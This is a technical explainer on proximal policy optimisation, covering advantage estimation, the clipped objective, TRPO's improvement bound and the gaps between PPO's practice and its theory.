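# Why proximal policy optimisation works, and what theory can and cannot yet explain

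## What is PPO, and what would a theory of it have to explain?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presented it as a simpler substitute for trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a 2015 method based on a proof of steady improvement. Engineers now use PPO to teach robots to walk, and variants of it to train language models. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) counts PPO among the most widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithms but calls its theoretical foundations incomplete.

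### The learning problem

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a loop. At each time step the learner observes a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment returns a reward $R$ and a new state. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot often used as a test problem, the state contains joint positions and speeds, an action sets the motor torques, and the reward grows with forward speed. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) describes language generation in the same way. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the new state is the old state with that token appended.

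The policy is the rule the learner uses to choose actions. In PPO it is a neural network with parameters θ that gives each action a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ in each state. The learner picks its actions at random according to these probabilities, so it tries different actions in the same state. A rollout is a recorded stretch of the learner's interaction with its environment.

What counts is the return, the sum of future rewards, in which a discount factor γ slightly below 1 shrinks later rewards:

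$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. The goal of training is to raise $J(\theta)$, the policy's average return from the start of the task.

Three quantities help to decide which actions deserve credit. The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the policy chooses every action. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the learner first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. Their difference is the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If the policy earns 10 on average from some state, and 12 after one action, that action has an advantage of 2. Nobody knows these numbers exactly in a large problem, so PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate $V$, and computes advantages from those estimates.

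### Why a plain gradient step needs fresh data

The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change θ:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a$ more probable in state $s$. Multiplying it by the advantage and averaging gives a step that favours better-than-average actions over worse ones. The basic form of the theorem uses $Q$ instead of the advantage. Lehmann (2024), in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, shows why either can be used. For any quantity $b(s)$ that does not depend on the action, the average of $b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over the policy's own actions equals $b(s)$ times the gradient of the total probability,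 which is zero because the total is always 1. Subtracting $V(s)$ from $Q$ to get the advantage therefore does not change the expected gradient and, in practice, removes much of the noise in its estimate.

The expectation is taken over states and actions that the *current* policy produces. An algorithm can estimate it from a batch of rollouts and take one step, but then the policy has changed and the batch comes from the wrong distribution. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method of this kind, therefore makes a single update and collects new data, which is slow when each batch requires thousands of simulated steps. Schulman and colleagues called reusing the batch with the same formula "not well-justified" and found that it often produced destructively large changes in the policy.

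### One iteration of PPO

PPO reuses each batch of samples for many gradient steps. It reweights the samples as the policy moves away from the one that collected them, and removes the incentive for the policy to move very far.

Each iteration begins by running the current policy for $T$ steps in each of several copies of the environment, often in parallel. For the rest of the iteration, this policy is called the old policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the program stores the probability it gave to each action taken.

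Next come the advantages. The critic allows an estimate after a single step, through the quantity

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Suppose the critic forecasts a return of 10, the action brings a reward of 1, and the forecast for the new state is 10.5. With γ = 0.99, $\delta_t$ is about 1.4: things went better than expected. This estimate has little noise but carries over every error of the critic. One can instead add up $k$ real rewards before turning to the critic, which shrinks the critic's influence and lets in more of the luck of the particular rollout. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed averaging the estimates for all $k$, with weights proportional to $1, \lambda, \lambda^2$ and so on. Most terms cancel, and what remains is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), here in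 the form that PPO cuts off at the end of a rollout of length $T$:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-1-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At λ = 0 the formula keeps only the one-step estimate. At λ = 1 it sums the discounted rewards in the rollout, adds the critic's discounted value for the last state as an estimate of later rewards, and subtracts the critic's value for the starting state. The usual choice for control problems is λ = 0.95. With γ = 0.99, the weight on $\delta$ then halves about every eleven steps into the future.

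The program then starts to change θ. For each stored action it computes the probability ratio

$$r(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

which equals 1 at the outset. An action that had probability 0.5 and now has 0.6 gets a ratio of 1.2. The average of $r$ times $A$ over the old data is the surrogate objective, a stand-in for the true expected reward. PPO-Clip, the usual version of the algorithm, maximises a modified form of it:

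$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\min\big(r A,\; \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)\big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer endpoint, where ε is often 0.2. Once a sample's ratio leaves this interval in the direction its advantage favours, the sample stops contributing to the gradient. Each iteration starts with $r = 1$, where the gradient of $L$ equals the policy gradient, so the first step is an ordinary policy-gradient step. Döring and colleagues base their analysis on this, treating PPO as A2C with extra, increasingly biased steps between the ordinary ones.

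Those extra steps come from passing over the batch several times. In each pass, or epoch, the program shuffles the samples, splits them into minibatches and takes one gradient step on each. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains that shuffling matters because neighbouring moments of a rollout are similar, and a minibatch of near-duplicates carries little information. The critic is trained on the same minibatches to reduce the squared difference between its forecasts and the returns in the data. Many implementations also add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. After the last epoch, the program replaces the old policy with the new one, discards the batch and begins the next iteration.

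For simulated robots, the 2017 paper used rollouts of 2,048 steps, minibatches of 64 samples and 10 epochs. If each batch is one rollout, PPO takes 320 gradient steps on it, where A2C would take one. Over a million time steps, the policy network receives about 156,000 updates from 488 batches. The paper's settings for Atari games were much more conservative. Eight copies of the game supplied 128 steps each, and three epochs with minibatches of 256 gave 12 gradient steps per batch. The clip range started at 0.1 and shrank to zero during training.

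### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Two measures of the distance between probability distributions recur in the theory. The total variation distance between $p$ and $q$ is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average log-ratio:

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|, \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

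If the old policy gives each of two actions in a state a probability of 0.5, and the new policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the total variation distance is 0.1 and the KL divergence from old to new is about 0.020. The probability ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, the edges of the clip range at ε = 0.2. In the first update on Hopper that Schulman and colleagues plotted, the policy also moved by a KL divergence of about 0.02, which gives a rough idea of the size of a normal PPO update.

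The measures behave differently for larger moves. If the new probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the total variation distance is 0.49, and it can never exceed 1. The KL divergence from old to new is 1.61, and it grows without limit as the new probability of the second action approaches zero. The KL divergence from new to old is only 0.64. The 2017 paper measures from old to new and Santana from new to old, but the direction makes little difference for small moves (0.0204 against 0.0201 in the first example). Both quantities describe a single state. Comparing whole policies requires an average or a maximum over states, and the choice between them matters a good deal for proofs.

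The other version of the algorithm, PPO-KL, replaces clipping with a penalty. It subtracts β times the average KL divergence from the surrogate objective. The adaptive form halves β after an update if the KL divergence was less than two thirds of a target value, and doubles β if it was more than one and a half times the target.

### What the 2017 paper found

Schulman and colleagues first compared objectives, keeping the rest of the algorithm fixed. They trained small networks on seven simulated control tasks for a million steps each, with three random seeds per task, and rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1.

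| Objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, best of three targets | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty, best of four strengths | 0.72 |

The best-supported finding is the large gap between the first row and the others. Unrestrained repeated steps on old data did worse than a random policy on average, although the average is negative only because of one task, the running robot HalfCheetah. Clipping's lead over the KL penalty is much smaller, at 0.08 on 21 runs. The paper gives no spread around the averages, and clipping at 0.3 scored below most of the penalty settings. These results show that PPO needs some restraint, but they are weak evidence that it should be clipping.

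The paper then compared PPO-Clip with earlier methods, including TRPO, A2C and a policy gradient with an adaptive step size, and PPO did best on almost all the control tasks. On 49 Atari games, the ranking depended on the measure. PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training, a measure that favours fast learners, on 30 games, compared with 18 for ACER (an actor-critic method that replays old experience) and one for A2C. But ACER did best on 28 games over the last 100 episodes, and PPO on 19. The case for PPO on Atari was therefore that it did about as well as ACER, which is much more complicated. The paper also showed PPO training a simulated humanoid to run towards moving targets and get up after cubes knocked it over.

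"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" supports its method only with experiments. It motivates the clipped objective as a pessimistic version of the surrogate objective and uses terms from TRPO, but it contains no theorem about how a PPO update affects expected reward.

### Where PPO runs today

The original algorithm is most firmly established in robotics. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, call it the de facto standard for training legged robots. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) describes it the same way for sim-to-real work in general, in which a policy learns in simulation and then controls a physical machine. In a typical case, *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO trains on data from 4,096 simulated humanoids, with 5 epochs of 4 minibatches each per iteration, and the finished policy runs on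 the real robot with no further training.

The scale of PPO training has grown since 2017. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) uses 20,000 training iterations and 1.966 billion samples, nearly two thousand times as many samples as the original control benchmark. Each simulated robot provides only 24 steps per iteration. PPO discards every batch after using it, but this hardly matters when data is so easy to generate.

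Such wide use of PPO is some evidence that it works, but not much evidence about why. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) chose PPO because it handles continuous actions and images, runs fast on many parallel simulations, and had been used in earlier sim-to-real work, so the choice was partly custom. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) cautions that progress in such training also depends on the design of rewards and terrain and on the stability of the simulator. PPO also has competition now. Sabatini and colleagues found that soft actor-critic, a method that learns from the data of all its past policies, matched PPO across several legged robots after they changed how it sets up its policy and computes its targets.

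In language models, PPO became well known through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model of human preferences. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still calls it the principal algorithm for that purpose. The critic accounts for much of PPO's memory and compute use, since it is usually another large network. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes it. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) holds that GRPO and PPO differ only in how they compute the advantage. GRPO keeps the ratio and the clipping, usually with an added KL penalty that keeps the model close to a fixed reference. Theoretical results about clipping are therefore relevant to GRPO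 too, but results that depend on an accurate critic may not apply to it.

GRPO and its descendants now dominate much of this field. DeepSeek used GRPO with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format to train its reasoning model R1-Zero (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026). ByteDance and MiniMax developed variants that alter the clipping, DAPO and CISPO respectively (*APPO*, 2026). *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) calls GRPO the predominant algorithm for agents, meaning language models that act over many steps with tools.

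PPO with a critic is still used. *T1* (2026) trains an agent for computer terminals with a separate full-size critic and the original clip range of 0.2, but with γ = λ = 1, so the advantage is the final score minus the critic's forecast of it. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trains a critic that writes out its reasoning before it gives a value, then updates the policy with PPO.

### What a theory should deliver

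A theory of PPO would have to settle four separate matters, and a proof of one leaves the others open.

To explain improvement, a theory must establish when a single iteration produces a policy that earns at least as much expected reward as the old one. The surrogate objective can rise while the true reward falls, because the surrogate relies on states that the old policy visited. TRPO's theory addresses this risk for an idealised algorithm, but how much of that protection carries over to PPO is an open question.

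Convergence depends on the whole training run. An algorithm can improve at every iteration and still stall far from its goal if the gains shrink like 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. It can also converge though some iterations lose reward. An algorithm may converge to a stationary point, where the gradient of expected reward is zero but the policy may be mediocre. Global convergence means reaching the highest possible expected reward.

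A theory of PPO also has to explain data reuse, which is what separates PPO from A2C. In the 2017 control experiments, 319 of every 320 gradient steps used samples from an earlier version of the policy. A useful theory would bound the resulting error in terms of how far the policy has moved since the samples were collected, so that an engineer could work out how many epochs are too many. Döring and colleagues knew of no earlier convergence result that covered the repeated, reshuffled use of one batch.

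Another question is whether the components and settings people use are the right ones. PPO's derivation does not explain why ε = 0.2 should work better than 0.1, or why control tasks should tolerate ten epochs when the Atari runs used three. Practitioners also add "code-level optimisations" to the core algorithm, such as rescaling the advantages in every minibatch. The 2026 humanoid work adjusts the learning rate to keep the KL divergence near 0.01, and Schulman and colleagues had already used KL divergence to adjust the step size in their own humanoid runs. Such a rule limits changes to the policy whether or not clipping does, so a correct theorem about the clipped objective alone might not explain why a given robot learned to walk.

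## What guarantee inspired PPO, and where is it given up?

PPO has no improvement theorem of its own, but it simplifies TRPO, which does. TRPO's theorem gives a lower bound on the reward a new policy earns, based on how far it has moved from the old one. This bound builds on an older, exact formula.

### An exact formula for the gain

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to write the difference between two policies' expected returns using only the old policy's advantages. The proof takes a few lines. Let the new policy π produce a rollout, and at each step compute

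$$R_t + \gamma V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1}) - V_{\text{old}}(s_t),$$

where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the old policy's exact value function. For a given state and action, the first two terms average to $Q_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)$, so the whole expression averages to the advantage $A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)$.

Now add these quantities up along the rollout, with weight $\gamma^t$ at step $t$. The value terms cancel in pairs, because each step adds $\gamma^{t+1}V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1})$ and the next step subtracts it again. Only the rewards and the very first value survive:

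$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(R_t + \gamma V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1}) - V_{\text{old}}(s_t)\big) = \sum_t \gamma^t R_t \;-\; V_{\text{old}}(s_0)$$

Over many rollouts of the new policy, the sum of rewards averages to $J(\pi)$. Both policies start from the same distribution of states, so $V_{\text{old}}(s_0)$ averages to $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$. The result is the performance difference identity:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_{\text{old}}(s,a)\big]$$

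Here $d_\pi$ is the discounted state distribution, the share of time π spends in each state, with later steps weighted less. The factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, turns a per-step average into a total for the task.

The identity is exact. It implies that a new policy cannot be worse than the old one if its expected advantage is at least zero in every state. Because the advantages are estimated and one network serves all states, an update will usually make the expected advantage negative in some states. Whether the new policy is better overall then depends on how often it visits those states. The distribution $d_\pi$ gives these frequencies, but sampling from it requires running the new policy, so an optimiser that tries hundreds of parameter settings per batch would need fresh rollouts for each one.

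The surrogate objective avoids this by taking its states from the old policy:

$$L_{\text{sur}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{old}},\,a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,r\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a)\,\big]$$

The ratio $r$ corrects for the change in the actions, and nothing corrects for the change in the states.

The surrogate can predict an improvement when the return actually falls. Consider a two-step task with no discounting. At the start, the learner can take 1 point and stop, or enter a second room, where a safe action earns 2 points and a reckless one loses 10. The old policy enters the room once in 100 attempts and then almost always acts safely, so it earns about 1.01 on average. A candidate policy always enters and always acts recklessly. Entering has an advantage of 0.99 and recklessness one of −12, but the surrogate weights the second by only 0.01, because the old policy reaches the room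 in 1% of rollouts. The surrogate therefore gives a gain of 0.99 − 0.12, or 0.87. Because the candidate reaches the room every time, its return actually changes by 0.99 − 12, a loss of about 11.

The damage took two changes. The candidate had to go somewhere new, and it had to behave differently once it was there.

### The improvement bound

Kakade and Langford limited the damage by mixing policies. At each step, their new policy follows the old one with probability 1 − α and a candidate policy with probability α, and they proved a minimum gain for every α. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, called such mixtures unwieldy in practice and extended the result to any pair of policies. Let $D$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and ξ the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Then

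$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; \frac{L_{\text{sur}}(\pi)}{1-\gamma} \;-\; \frac{4\,\xi\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D^2$$

The proof runs both policies on the same random numbers, pairing their choices so that in any state the policies pick different actions with probability at most $D$. Advantages average to zero under the old policy, so only the disagreements contribute to the new policy's expected advantage in a state, and each contributes at most 2ξ. The expected advantage therefore lies within 2ξ$D$ of zero, and the surrogate cannot exceed 2ξ$D$.

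After $t$ steps the two policies are still in the same state unless they have disagreed at least once, which happens with probability at most $1-(1-D)^t$. Only in that case can the surrogate be wrong about step $t$, and then by at most 4ξ$D$, since each policy's states give an expected advantage within 2ξ$D$ of zero. The discounted sum over all steps is

$$\frac{4\,\xi\,\gamma\,D^2}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma D)} \;\le\; \frac{4\,\xi\,\gamma\,D^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

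The penalty contains a square because the surrogate's error requires two disagreements between the old and new policies, as in the two-room task. The square also makes the bound useful, because halving a small step roughly halves the surrogate gain but divides the penalty by four. So if the surrogate can rise at all, some step is small enough to guarantee improvement.

Sources differ on the constant in the theorem. *Muesli* (2021) also obtains 4, but by first limiting how much the state distribution can shift, and *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) restates the theorem with 4. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 2 and keeps ξ as the largest absolute advantage, a version that the 2015 proof does not support. Kakade and Langford's bound does contain a 2, but it uses the candidate policy's largest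 *average* advantage in any state in place of ξ.

The bound leads directly to an algorithm: repeatedly choose the policy that maximises the right-hand side. At the old policy, the surrogate and the distance are both zero, so the right-hand side is zero and its maximum is at least zero. The true gain is at least as large as the right-hand side, so expected reward never falls from one policy to the next. The 2015 version penalises KL divergence instead of squared distance. Pinsker's inequality, TV² ≤ KL/2, justifies this substitution, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that it works for KL divergence in either direction. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), an attempt to unify the algorithms used on language models, still takes the 2015 bound as its first theorem.

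### How small a step the bound allows

The bound can certify an improvement only if the surrogate term exceeds the penalty. Since the surrogate is at most 2ξ$D$, the theorem requires

$$\frac{2\xi D}{1-\gamma} > \frac{4\xi\gamma D^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad D < \frac{1-\gamma}{2\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.99 the limit is about 0.005. The last step of the proof rounds the penalty up, and without this step the limit doubles to (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.01. The table gives the amounts at γ = 0.99, in multiples of ξ.

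| Largest distance $D$ | Highest possible surrogate term | Penalty in the theorem | Penalty before rounding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.005 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 3.96 | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 396 | 36 |

These figures assume the most favourable update, which shifts probability from the worst actions to the best ones in every state. Most updates gain less, so they would have to be even smaller. The largest gain the theorem can guarantee is one quarter of ξ, at a distance of about 0.0025.

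Qi and colleagues note that, in any one state, the total variation distance equals half the average of |r − 1| over actions drawn from the old policy. Even if every ratio in every state stayed within the clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, the distance could reach 0.1, as in the earlier example with two actions. That is ten times the more generous limit and twenty times the one in the theorem. Limiting the distance to 0.01 through the ratios alone would require an ε of 0.02, and clipping would have to keep the ratios inside the interval, which it often fails to do in real runs.

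To interpret the limit, suppose γ = 0.99, so that rewards matter over roughly the next 100 steps. At a distance of 0.01, the two policies choose differently about once in that span, so a second disagreement, the kind that the surrogate does not account for, is still fairly rare. At 0.1 they differ about ten times, and most of the new policy's rollout may take place in states that the surrogate weights incorrectly.

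When the bound fails to certify an improvement, the new policy may still be better. The penalty allows for the worst environment with the given γ and ξ, where every deviation leads to states in which the new policy does badly. In most tasks, a robot that bends its knee slightly more ends up in a state similar to the one it would have reached anyway. A proof would probably have to use facts of this kind about the environment to remove the problem. Kakade and Langford remark that their own bound, which has the same limit of (1 − γ)/γ on α, is exact for a suitable two-state task, though they do not give the example.

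### What TRPO gave up

TRPO, the algorithm that people actually run, differs from the one in the theorem. Schulman and colleagues listed most of the changes themselves.

TRPO first replaced the penalty with a constraint, maximising the surrogate among all policies whose KL divergence from the old one is at most δ. It did so because the theoretical penalty led to "prohibitively small steps", and a smaller coefficient that worked reliably was hard to find. The constraint removes the guarantee of improvement, because the method no longer weighs the surrogate gain against the penalty. A policy at the edge of the trust region may have gained far less on the surrogate than the bound subtracts. In the 2015 experiments, TRPO nevertheless solved all four control problems with δ = 0.01, while a natural-gradient method with a fixed penalty coefficient did well on the two easier ones but never learned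 to hop or walk forwards, even with its step size tuned.

That value of δ is already well outside the range the guarantee covers. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.01 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.07.

The theorem also needs the largest KL divergence over all states, but TRPO constrains only the average. Schulman and colleagues explained that a separate constraint for every state would be impractical. However, a state that makes up one thousandth of the data could have a KL divergence of 10, a complete change of behaviour, and add only 0.01 to the average, which is the permitted limit. The surrogate is least reliable in such rarely visited states, as the two-room task shows. The 2015 paper compared the two constraints only on balancing a pole on a cart with a six-parameter policy, because the maximum was too hard to compute on other problems. Learning was slightly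 slower with the maximum but otherwise similar, which is weak evidence that the average is an adequate substitute in networks with thousands of parameters.

Two years later the average received some theoretical support. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a bound with the penalty

$$\frac{2\gamma\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{old}}}\big[\text{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\text{old}})\big],$$

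where κ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected advantage. One maximum over states has gone and another remains inside κ. Since the surrogate cannot exceed κ, this bound too can certify a gain only for an average distance below (1 − γ)/2γ, the same 0.005 as before.

Achiam and colleagues proved that an update that solves the constrained problem exactly can lower the expected return by at most √(2δ)γκ/(1 − γ)². With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 1,400κ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, so the bound exceeds any possible fall unless κ is below about 0.07. The result shows that limiting average divergence limits how far the return can fall, which had not been proved in 2015, but it cannot explain why TRPO usually improves the policy.

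Sun and colleagues later rewrote the average bound so that it could be computed from samples, with a penalty of γξ/(1 − γ) times the average of |r − 1|. At γ = 0.99 the penalty is 99ξ times that average, while the surrogate is at most ξ times it. The bound is valid, but at this discount factor it is never positive, so it can never guarantee an improvement. It is a reason to monitor the average of |r − 1|, but it doesn't show how large that average can safely be.

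Another gap is that the theorem assumes exact advantages. Schulman and colleagues said only that they left out estimation error for simplicity and that Kakade and Langford's treatment of it would carry over. That treatment is demanding. Before every update, the 2002 algorithm collects enough samples to estimate the candidate policy's average advantage to within a third of a chosen tolerance, and it stops if the estimate is below two thirds of the tolerance. With high probability, every update it makes then improves the policy. The algorithm also needs to restart the environment in states drawn from a distribution the user chooses, which is rarely possible with a physical robot, though a simulator may allow it.

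TRPO makes no such check, but its original experiments used a million simulated steps per update for the hopping and walking robots, with action values computed from actual sums of rewards. PPO's control experiments used 2,048 steps per update and a critic. The smaller batch makes the advantage estimates noisier, and the critic adds systematic errors that a larger batch would not average away. If the estimates are wrong, increasing the surrogate may make the policy worse, and keeping the step small only limits how much worse it gets.

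Finally, TRPO solves its constrained problem only approximately. It treats the surrogate as linear in the parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic. The best direction is then the solution $x$ of $Fx = g$, where $g$ is the surrogate's gradient and $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how fast the KL divergence grows in each direction. $F$ has as many rows and columns as the policy has parameters, so it is too big to store for large networks. TRPO therefore uses the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of $F$ with vectors. Schulman and colleagues found ten iterations sufficient. TRPO then takes the longest step that the quadratic approximation allows and shortens it until the surrogate, computed without the linear approximation, has improved and the average KL divergence is within δ.

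Replacing exact maximisation with an approximate solver weakens the proof less than the other substitutions do. Improvement is guaranteed for any policy that keeps the right-hand side of the bound from being negative, so an approximate solution would be enough if the program checked it against that bound. TRPO instead checks the surrogate and the average divergence, which is a looser test. The 2015 TRPO paper reports that without this check, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

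### What PPO gave up

By 2017, TRPO had already departed from the theorem, and PPO went further for practical reasons. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" describes TRPO as relatively complicated and as incompatible with networks that contain random noise, such as dropout, or that share parameters between policy and critic. Schulman and colleagues wanted a method that needed only ordinary gradients, so PPO drops TRPO's constraint, conjugate gradient method and final check. It accepts whatever policy it has reached at the end of the last epoch.

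The bound still holds after repeated epochs on the same data, because it compares the final policy with the policy that collected the data, whatever path the optimiser took between them. But each epoch can move the two policies further apart, and as Sun and colleagues point out, the bound weakens until it guarantees nothing. The bound does not cover data from earlier iterations, because earlier policies collected it. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse* (2021) derives a replacement bound for samples from the last $M$ policies. Its penalty also grows with the distances between those earlier policies, and with $M = 1$ it reduces to a standard bound for data from the current policy alone.

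PPO-KL stays closer to the theory, because its KL-divergence penalty has the same form as the one in the original theorem. On the same scale as β, the theoretical coefficient obtained with Pinsker's inequality is 2ξγ/(1 − γ), or 198ξ at γ = 0.99, and ξ is at least 1 in any implementation that rescales advantages to a standard deviation of 1. The fixed values of β in the 2017 paper ranged from 0.3 to 10. Penalties of that size discourage large policy changes, but they are far too weak to guarantee that the changes stay small.

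The adaptive version doubles β when an update moves the policy too far and halves it when the update moves the policy too little. The starting value of β hardly matters, because ten iterations can change it by a factor of a thousand. However, each correction affects only the next update. If an update overshoots, PPO-KL keeps the new policy, whereas TRPO would have shortened the step. Schulman and colleagues reported that large misses were rare, and they chose the thresholds for changing β by rule of thumb.

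"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" argues for adapting β because no single value suits every problem, or even one problem from start to finish. Its results offer little support for this claim. Fixed penalties of 1, 3 and 10 scored 0.71, 0.72 and 0.69 on the control benchmark, while the three adaptive targets scored 0.68, 0.74 and 0.71. Seven similar tasks may be too few to show the difficulty, and the failure of the fixed-penalty natural gradient in 2015 is better evidence for it. PPO-KL was the easier version to analyse because it keeps an explicit divergence in its objective, and an idealised form of it was later proved to converge.

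PPO-Clip departs furthest from the theorem because its objective contains no measure of distance between policies. A KL penalty at least defines a trust region implicitly, for some δ that depends on β. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) draws this contrast and concludes that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region, although it also cites a separate framework, mirror learning, as a source of guarantees for clipping. PPO-Clip is still linked to the 2015 bound through total variation distance, which equals half the average of |r − 1|. Clipping removes the incentive to push |r − 1| beyond ε on each sample, and if every ratio stayed within ε of 1, the average would be small too. *Generalized Policy Improvement Algorithms with Theoretically Supported Sample Reuse* (2022) describes clipping as enforcing the trust region only "heuristically".

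The 2017 paper also calls the clipped objective a lower bound on the policy's performance, but this is a weaker statement than the TRPO theorem. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms ensures that the objective never exceeds the surrogate. However, the surrogate can exceed the true gain because it takes its states from the old policy, and the clipped objective subtracts nothing for that error. The clipped objective also has no term for an action that the old policy could have taken but didn't take in the batch, however far the update moves that action's probability.

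## What does the clipped objective reward?

The clipped objective is an average over samples, so it is easiest to understand by following one stored action through the epochs. The program estimates the action's advantage before the first gradient step and then keeps it fixed, so only the ratio r changes.

### Four cases for one sample

The table gives the clipped objective, with ε = 0.2, for an action with an advantage of 2 and one with an advantage of −1, after the policy has made each action either 1.5 times as probable as before or half as probable.

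| A | r | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective (the smaller) | Slope in r | Weight on ∇log π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the slope times r. Because the gradient of r is r∇log π, this product is the weight on ∇log π in the sample's gradient. When the weight is positive, the sample's contribution to the update makes the action more probable. At r = 1 the weights are 2 and −1.

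In the first and last rows, the policy has moved in the direction the advantage favours and the ratio has passed the edge of the range. The objective is flat there, so the sample contributes no gradient. In the middle rows, the policy has moved in the wrong direction, and the objective keeps its slope however far the ratio has gone. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) combines these cases into one rule, under which a sample contributes rA∇log π if its ratio is inside the range or if r − 1 and A have opposite signs, and nothing otherwise.

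Ratios can move the wrong way because one network serves every state. An update that makes an action more probable where it is useful may also do so in a similar state where it is harmful. The minimum in the formula handles such cases. With clip(r)A alone, the second row would have a value of 1.6 and a slope of zero, so a good action that had lost half its probability would get no gradient to restore it. As Schulman and colleagues explain, the minimum removes the effect of a change in the ratio only when that change would improve the objective.

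### A ceiling but no floor

Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, proves that a shorter formula gives the same objective:

$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big) = \min\big(rA,\ A + \epsilon|A|\big)$$

Clipping r and then multiplying by A is the same as clipping rA to the interval from A − ε|A| to A + ε|A|. The objective takes the minimum of rA and this clipped value, so only the upper limit has any effect. OpenAI's documentation page *Proximal Policy Optimization* gives this limit as (1 + ε)A for positive advantages and (1 − ε)A for negative ones, and OpenAI's teaching code uses the same form.

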